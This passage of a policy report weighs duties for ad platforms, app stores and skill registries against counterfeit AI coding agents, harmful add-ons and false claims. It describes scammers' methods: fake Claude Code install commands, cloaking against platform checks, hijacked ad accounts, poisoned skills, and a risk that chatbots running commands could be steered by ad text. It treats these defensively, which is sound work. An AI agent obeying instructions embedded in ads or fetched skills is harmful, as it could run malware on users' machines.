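A spending limit caps what a new account can spend until it has built up a record. According to a 2022 internal Meta analysis described by Carrier Management, seven in ten new advertisers were promoting scams, illegal goods or poor-quality products. New accounts are therefore a sensible target, though some of those advertisers may have been honest. Google's *Account security and safety* lists daily spending limits among its protections but gives no figures on their effect.

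Suppose a click costs $2 and a fake page compromises one organisation for every 245 visitors, as the fake Claude Desktop page on Bing did. An advertising account that spends $1,000 a day would buy 500 clicks and compromise about two organisations a day. A $50 daily limit would cut that to about one every ten days. A criminal could get round the limit with 20 accounts, which would cost only $600 at $30 each, so platforms would also need identity checks to make accounts more expensive.

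A spending limit on new accounts doesn't stop scammers who use stolen ones. Push Security notes that a hijacked account with a large budget can run thousands of ads before anyone flags it. The limit mainly burdens honest new advertisers, such as a start-up that wants to spend $5,000 in its launch week. The platform could lift the limit for advertisers who verify early.

### Permission to use a product's name

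Google has had a version of this rule for more than ten years. Google (2015) announced that an ad for free desktop software must name the program and lead to its main distribution site. The current rule, in Google's *Other restricted businesses*, covers installers, browser extensions and plug-ins. A publisher applies to Google for recognition as the official source, and ads for the program must then lead to the approved site.

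CoinSun nevertheless ran about 400 ads for a fake version of Atlas, a free desktop browser, and other criminals advertised fake copies of Homebrew. Google doesn't explain how it recognises software ads. The fake pages often gave visitors a command to run instead of a file to download, so a system that looks for downloads might have missed them. The rule also exempts cloud services, and an agent that relies on a remote AI model could pass for one. These failures don't show how many fake ads the rule has stopped.

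Anthropic can also make a trademark complaint, but only about specific advertisers. Google's *Trademarks* restricts ads that use a brand misleadingly, but not the use of brand names as search keywords or in the main part of the displayed web address. The name of a site like claude-code-macos.com, one of Graphika's examples, would not break the rule by itself. After a successful complaint, Google generally restricts later ads that lead to the same domain, but attackers can register another.

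The best evidence for checking permission in advance comes from pharmacy ads. In February 2010, under pressure from the US Department of Justice, Google agreed to accept pharmacy ads only from sellers certified by the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP). Chesnes, Dai and Jin (2014), in *Banning Foreign Pharmacies from Sponsored Search*, measured the effect using click data from the major search engines. Google had already barred uncertified pharmacies, but its screening had let some through. After the change, paid clicks fell to nearly zero for uncertified pharmacies and for those certified only by other bodies.

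A few uncertified pharmacies still got through by posing as sellers of nutritional supplements. Even so, the result suggests that Google can make an imperfect rule work when it has a strong reason to, such as the $500 million it forfeited in a 2011 settlement. Fake agents may be harder to keep out, because a malware site lasts only days, while a pharmacy needs to keep its customers.

To check ads for agents, the platform could first collect product names and official web addresses from software makers. It would then examine each ad's text, keywords and landing page. If a listed name appeared in any of these and the page offered a download, an installation command or a login, the ad could run only if the page was on the maker's list or the advertiser had the maker's permission. On domains where users can publish pages, such as claude.ai, only the domain's owner or someone it had approved could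 advertise those pages.

Google already has a similar rule for official documents. Its *Government documents and services* policy allows only governments and authorised providers to advertise them, but advertisers can declare that the rule doesn't apply to their ads. A scammer would make that declaration, so the platform would have to check the advertised page before accepting it.

If 10,000 advertisers a year each needed an hour of manual review, at $50 an hour for staff, the platform would pay $500,000, compared with Meta's estimate of $2 billion for verifying every advertiser. Software makers would have to keep their lists current, and resellers would have to prove their status.

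The check would be less effective in a skill registry, where honest publishers often use other companies' names, and it would do nothing to stop a seller like Air AI.

### Checking the destination again

Rechecking an ad's destination page can catch one that turned malicious after approval, whoever bought the ad. Nobody has published a catch rate for such checks. A weekly check would have missed the peak of the campaign that Trend Micro tracked, which began on 8 April and had its busiest day on 10 April, so platforms would probably need to check more often.

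If a platform visited each ad's page every hour as a Mac user and as a Windows user, from each of two countries, it would make 96 visits a day per ad. For 10,000 software ads, at one cent a visit, it would spend about $3.5 million a year. Checking established advertisers less often would cost much less, but hijackers would have more time before the next check.

When an ad names a product, the most useful check is whether the install command on its landing page matches the one the product's maker publishes. This avoids many of the false alarms that come from judging installers by their behaviour. A scammer who recognises the platform's visits can still defeat the check by cloaking, or showing the platform a harmless page. In a registry, ClawHub's daily re-scans serve the same purpose, but they miss anything a skill fetches from its publisher's server. Neither check can verify a seller's earnings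 claims.

### Protecting advertisers' accounts

Two-factor sign-in requires a second proof of identity, such as a phone code, as well as a password. A Microsoft study, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), estimated that it cut the risk of a break-in to a business account by 99.22%, from about 1% to 0.008%. Google's *Making you safer with 2SV* reports that break-ins fell by only 50% after Google switched it on automatically for more than 150 million people. Google's figure is probably the better guide to what a compulsory rule would achieve, because organisations that choose two-factor sign-in may be more careful in other ways.

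Neither figure covers ad accounts. Some agency staff in AdExchanger's report approved the thieves' sign-in prompts themselves, which passkeys would have prevented. A passkey is a cryptographic key that stays on the user's device. Google's *Security requirements* explains that it works only on the genuine web address, so a copied login page can't use it.

Google planned to require advertisers to use a passkey for certain sensitive actions from 15 July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google Ads will require passkeys for sensitive actions from July 15*. But people can still sign in with a password and a text-message code, according to Google's *Use a passkey to complete sensitive actions*. Google's examples of sensitive actions include adding users and changing billing details, but not placing ads. A thief who gets the password and code could therefore still run fake Claude Code ads on the account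 owner's card.

In November, Cato Networks reported ads that included some under a nutrition company's name. These ads suggest that this still happens, though any thieves may have got in before July. A stronger rule would require a passkey the first time an account advertises a domain or a kind of product.

Account owners bear most of the inconvenience. Passkeys rule out shared agency logins, and a new passkey may not work for up to a week. In a pilot, Google blocks people with free email addresses from sensitive actions, which affects the smallest businesses most. Google also lets accounts require a second administrator's approval for sensitive changes, but a one-person business has no second administrator.

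Account owners and their agencies also bear most of the losses. Two of the three agencies in AdExchanger's report said they had lost millions of dollars, and all three had mostly covered their clients' losses themselves. When Google gives refunds, they are partial and come as advertising credit. A duty to return everything that thieves spent on its ads would give Google a stronger reason to stop them.

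### Deadlines and warnings

A deadline for acting on reports can help against all three kinds of fraud, but only once someone has noticed the fraud. Suppose a fake ad draws the same number of visitors each day for six days, and someone reports it at the end of the first. Under Taiwan's 24-hour limit, the platform would remove it by the end of the second day and prevent two-thirds of the visits. The SCAM Act would allow 96 hours, so the ad could stay up for five days, and removal would prevent only a sixth of the visits.

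Removing one page also achieves little when attackers use many. In the first claude.ai wave that Trend Micro reported, at least 45 shared conversations drew 289 recorded visits, about six each. A useful removal deadline would cover every ad from the same account or payment card, and every copy of the page. No published evidence isolates the effect of deadlines, because Taiwan introduced its limit alongside other measures. Platforms would pay for faster reviewers, and some honest advertisers would lose sales when hurried reviewers believed false reports.

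Warnings limit the damage after a fake agent has got through. The U.S. Senate's bill would require a platform to tell the person who reported an ad what it decided, but not to tell the people who clicked on the ad. Google and the app stores already know whom to contact, so a warning would cost little to send. There is no evidence yet on how many people would act on it.

Criminals would also imitate the warnings, because a fake security alert works well in a ClickFix attack. Genuine warnings should therefore contain no links or commands, and should also appear in the user's account so the user can confirm them.

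### Identity and signatures in registries

In a registry such as ClawHub, identity checks would achieve little without a limit on uploads from new publishers.

A signed release carries a cryptographic mark that only someone with the publisher's private key can make, so the installer can detect a file that someone else has altered. Signing would stop an attacker who had stolen a publisher's password but not the key, though not a criminal who signed their own malware. It would probably have stopped few of the fake coding-agent skills that AIR Security found, because only about 4% of the repositories belonged to developers whose access the attacker had stolen.

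No one has published a measure of how much either duty reduces fraud in agent registries. The registry would pay to build the system, and publishers would have to protect their keys.

| Duty | Counterfeit agents | Harmful add-ons | False claims | Evidence | Who pays most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertiser identity checks | Stops some from new accounts | Little effect | Misses them | Other fraud: up to 29% fewer scam ads in Meta's tests | Platform |
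| Brand authorisation | Stops most, if the platform recognises the ads | Stops a few impostors | Misses them | Other fraud: pharmacy ads, in Chesnes and colleagues | Platform, software makers and resellers |
| Repeated destination checks | Stops many, unless cloaked | Stops some, through re-scans | Misses them | None on catch rates | Platform |
| Protection against hijacking | Stops some from stolen accounts | Stops some from stolen publisher accounts | Misses them | Other accounts: 50% to 99% fewer break-ins | Account owners |
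| Spending limits for new accounts | Shrinks campaigns | No effect | Shrinks early campaigns | None on their effect | Honest new advertisers |
| Deadlines after a report | Limits later harm | Limits later harm | Works when the proof is clear | Other fraud: Taiwan, but combined with other measures | Platform and wrongly reported advertisers |
| Publisher identity and signed releases | Stops some in registries | Stops some from stolen accounts, and altered copies | Misses them | None for agent registries | Registry and publishers |
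| Warnings after removal | Reduces losses | Reduces losses | Helps buyers seek refunds | None | Platform |

### A hundred fake campaigns

Suppose criminals prepare 100 ad campaigns for counterfeit agents, 40 using new, unverified accounts, 20 using front companies and 40 using hijacked accounts. Assume that identity checks stop 70% of the campaigns from new accounts and none of the others, brand authorisation stops 75% of the campaigns that reach it, and repeated destination checks stop half. All these numbers are illustrative. At the 70% rate, identity checks stop 28 of the 100 campaigns, which is close to Meta's 29%, but no published measurements support the account shares or the other two rates.

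| Checks in place | New accounts | Front companies | Hijacked accounts | Campaigns that get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Identity | 12 | 20 | 40 | 72 |
| Identity and brand | 3 | 5 | 10 | 18 |
| Identity, brand and destination | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 9 |

Destination checks stop only nine campaigns here because they come last. Used alone, they would stop 50, compared with 28 for identity checks and 75 for brand authorisation. With all three in place, nine campaigns would get through. Dropping identity checks would raise that to 12.5, dropping destination checks to 18, and dropping brand authorisation to 36.

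Identity checks alone would rank above destination checks only if at least 72 of the 100 campaigns came from new accounts. At these rates, they could never rank above brand authorisation, because they would stop at most 70 campaigns even if every one came from a new account.

The ranking depends much more on whether the platform recognises that an ad offers a named product. If Google recognised only a third of the fake ads this way, and blocked 80% of those, brand authorisation would stop about 27 campaigns and fall to last place, just behind identity checks. Google's existing rule on desktop software may have this weakness.

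Criminals would also adapt. If half of the campaigns stopped by identity checks returned through hijacked accounts, those checks would stop only 14. Criminals stopped by brand authorisation could switch to ads that use no AI brand. In the campaign Trend Micro described, about 83% of the traffic came from people looking for AI development tools, but the same attackers also ran pages that offered to clean up or repair Macs. If half of the 75 campaigns blocked by brand authorisation returned with ads like these, it would stop only 37.5 and destination checks would stop more, though the returning campaigns would no longer be fake agents.

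A count of campaigns also leaves out their size. If each hijacked account reached five times as many people as each of the others, because of its higher spending limit, identity checks would protect only about 11% of the people the ads would have reached. Finally, the criminals who evade one check may be the best at evading the next. If the 18 campaigns left after brand authorisation were mostly cloaked, destination checks would stop far fewer than nine of them.

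### What honest developers would lose

Delay may hurt a small developer more than the fee. Google warns that an advertiser's verification status can take up to five business days to update. A developer who started verification on launch day could miss the week when interest in the product was highest. The platform could let such ads run under a low spending limit until it finishes the checks.

Fees also affect who gets approved. Chesnes and colleagues suggest that the NABP certified fewer pharmacies than LegitScript, a certifier the NABP endorsed, because the NABP required an application and a fee while LegitScript approved pharmacies for free. Registering an agent's name should therefore be free, and a developer without a trademark should be able to register by proving control of the product's website or code repository.

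Certification helped large firms in the pharmacy case. Chesnes and colleagues cite an audit in which pharmacies certified only by other bodies sold drugs of similar quality for 49% less than NABP-certified ones, yet Google's rule barred them from advertising there. After the 2011 settlement, unpaid clicks also shifted towards the largest certified sites. Brand authorisation should harm small companies less, because they could still advertise their own agents under their own names. Independent resellers face a greater risk, since a software maker could refuse permission to get rid of a cheaper rival. Resellers should be able to appeal with evidence that they supply the genuine product.

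Reviewers and competitors also have legitimate reasons to use a brand name. Google's trademark rules already allow informational pages, but a scammer's copy of Anthropic's documentation looks like one. The platform could let a reviewer include an installation command if the command fetches the software from the maker's registered address. The platform would need to recheck the page after approval, because a scammer could publish a harmless tutorial and then change the command.

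Identity checks also put private information at risk. Google publishes verified advertisers' names, locations and name changes, along with some organisations' contact details. A developer who works from home might reasonably not want strangers to know where they live. The platform could show the public only a business name and country, and disclose the rest only to the police and the courts. Developers who need to stay anonymous could still publish software without buying ads, as long as registries didn't require every publisher to prove their identity.

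A strict ad rule might also push fraud into unpaid search results. In the pharmacy study, pharmacies certified by other bodies recovered part of their lost traffic through unpaid links. Unpaid clicks to uncertified pharmacies rose by 422 a month and later fell 387 below the comparison level, but neither change was statistically significant. People could search for a pharmacy they already knew, but nobody searches for a counterfeit Claude page, so its owner would have to raise its search ranking, which is usually slower than buying an ad.

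Some criminals would manage it. Trend Micro found that within 24 hours of Anthropic accidentally releasing Claude Code's source code in March 2026, attackers had set up fake GitHub repositories containing password-stealing malware. Search engines could use the same registered addresses to show the official installation page above ads and ordinary results.

Criminals can also lose some of their audience when they switch platforms. Trend Micro recorded about 68 visits a day while the attackers mostly used GitLab, and about 19 a day in the two waves after they moved to claude.ai. But the company may have seen a smaller share of the later traffic, and it doesn't explain why the attackers moved.

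### Which company should carry which duty

A company that sells search ads can do all the advertising checks, because it knows the buyer, the search and the page the ad links to. It should spend most on checking ads that offer software, because wrong decisions about those do the most damage. A small ad network may be unable to afford to check every page hourly, but it can compare the pages with the software makers' lists and suspend an advertiser when a larger platform reports fraud.

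An app store holds the file and the developer's account, so identity checks, signatures and warnings suit it well. It should also check names, which could have kept the fake Perplexity extension out of the Chrome Web Store. The store should review an extension again when an update asks for new permissions, since such an update can make a harmless extension malicious.

A registry run by volunteers shouldn't have to collect passports. Collecting them would be expensive, and a leak would expose honest publishers. Upload limits, automated scans and signatures need less staff time. Volunteers may be unable to meet a 24-hour deadline at the weekend, so the registry could automatically hide a skill when a recognised security company reports it with evidence. The publisher could then appeal. The agent software could warn everyone who had installed the skill when they next opened the software.

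A chatbot that carries ads should have at least the same duties as a search engine. Thrad, which sells ads inside chatbots, promises to take advertisers "from idea to live campaign in under a minute", according to Check My Ads Institute. That leaves almost no time to check who is advertising or where the ad leads. The institute also warns that users may mistake an ad for part of the chatbot's answer. Someone who asks how to install Claude Code may therefore trust a sponsored command more than they would on a search page.

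The simplest rule would ban software ads from answers to installation questions and have the chatbot give the maker's registered address instead. The chatbot company would lose some revenue but need far fewer checks on those answers. If the chatbot can run commands for its user, it should never treat text from an ad as an instruction, because the user might not see the command before it runs.
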